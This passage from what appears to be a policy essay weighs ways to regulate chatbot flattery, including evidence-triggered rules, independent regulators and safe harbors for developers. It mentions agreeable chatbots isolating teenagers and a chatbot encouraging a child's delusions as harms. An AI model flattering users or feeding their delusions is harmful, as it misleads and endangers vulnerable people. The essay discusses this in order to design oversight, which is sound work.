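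Legislators could also start with a mild rule and write into the statute what evidence would tighten it. For example, a law could first require companies to measure flattery, then restrict flattery if randomized trials showed that agreeable chatbots made teenagers more isolated. This would answer critics who say that legislators are acting on a guess, and it would follow the gradual approach supported by Acemoglu and Jackson's model. The statute should also loosen the rule if the predicted harm doesn't appear. But the companies hold most of the data and would lose money if the rule were tightened, so the law would need to give outside researchers access while protecting users' private conversations.

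A regulator independent of the executive is the usual answer to the fear that the next president or governor will inherit the power to define truth. Its members could serve long, staggered terms, and a governor could remove them only for misconduct. These protections may not hold, though. In March 2025, Trump removed both Democratic members of the FTC, although a statute allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause. An independent regulator is also harder for voters to correct, and its members may come to share the outlook of the companies or experts they deal with. Such a regulator is better suited to checking evidence than to deciding what neutrality means.

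Safe harbors protect a company from liability if it takes specified steps. This addresses the complaint that nobody can tell in advance what "excessive" or "reasonable" means, and it reduces the temptation to strip a chatbot of all warmth. A state could protect any developer that tests for flattery with a published method, fixes what it finds and reports the results. But the protection shifts losses to users. If a chatbot still encourages a child's delusions after its developer has taken these steps, the child's family may be unable to recover anything. The developer also has little reason to do more than the listed steps. A legislature could limit these problems by shielding companies from state penalties while leaving injured people free to sue, and by withdrawing the protection from any company that knew its chatbot was causing harm.
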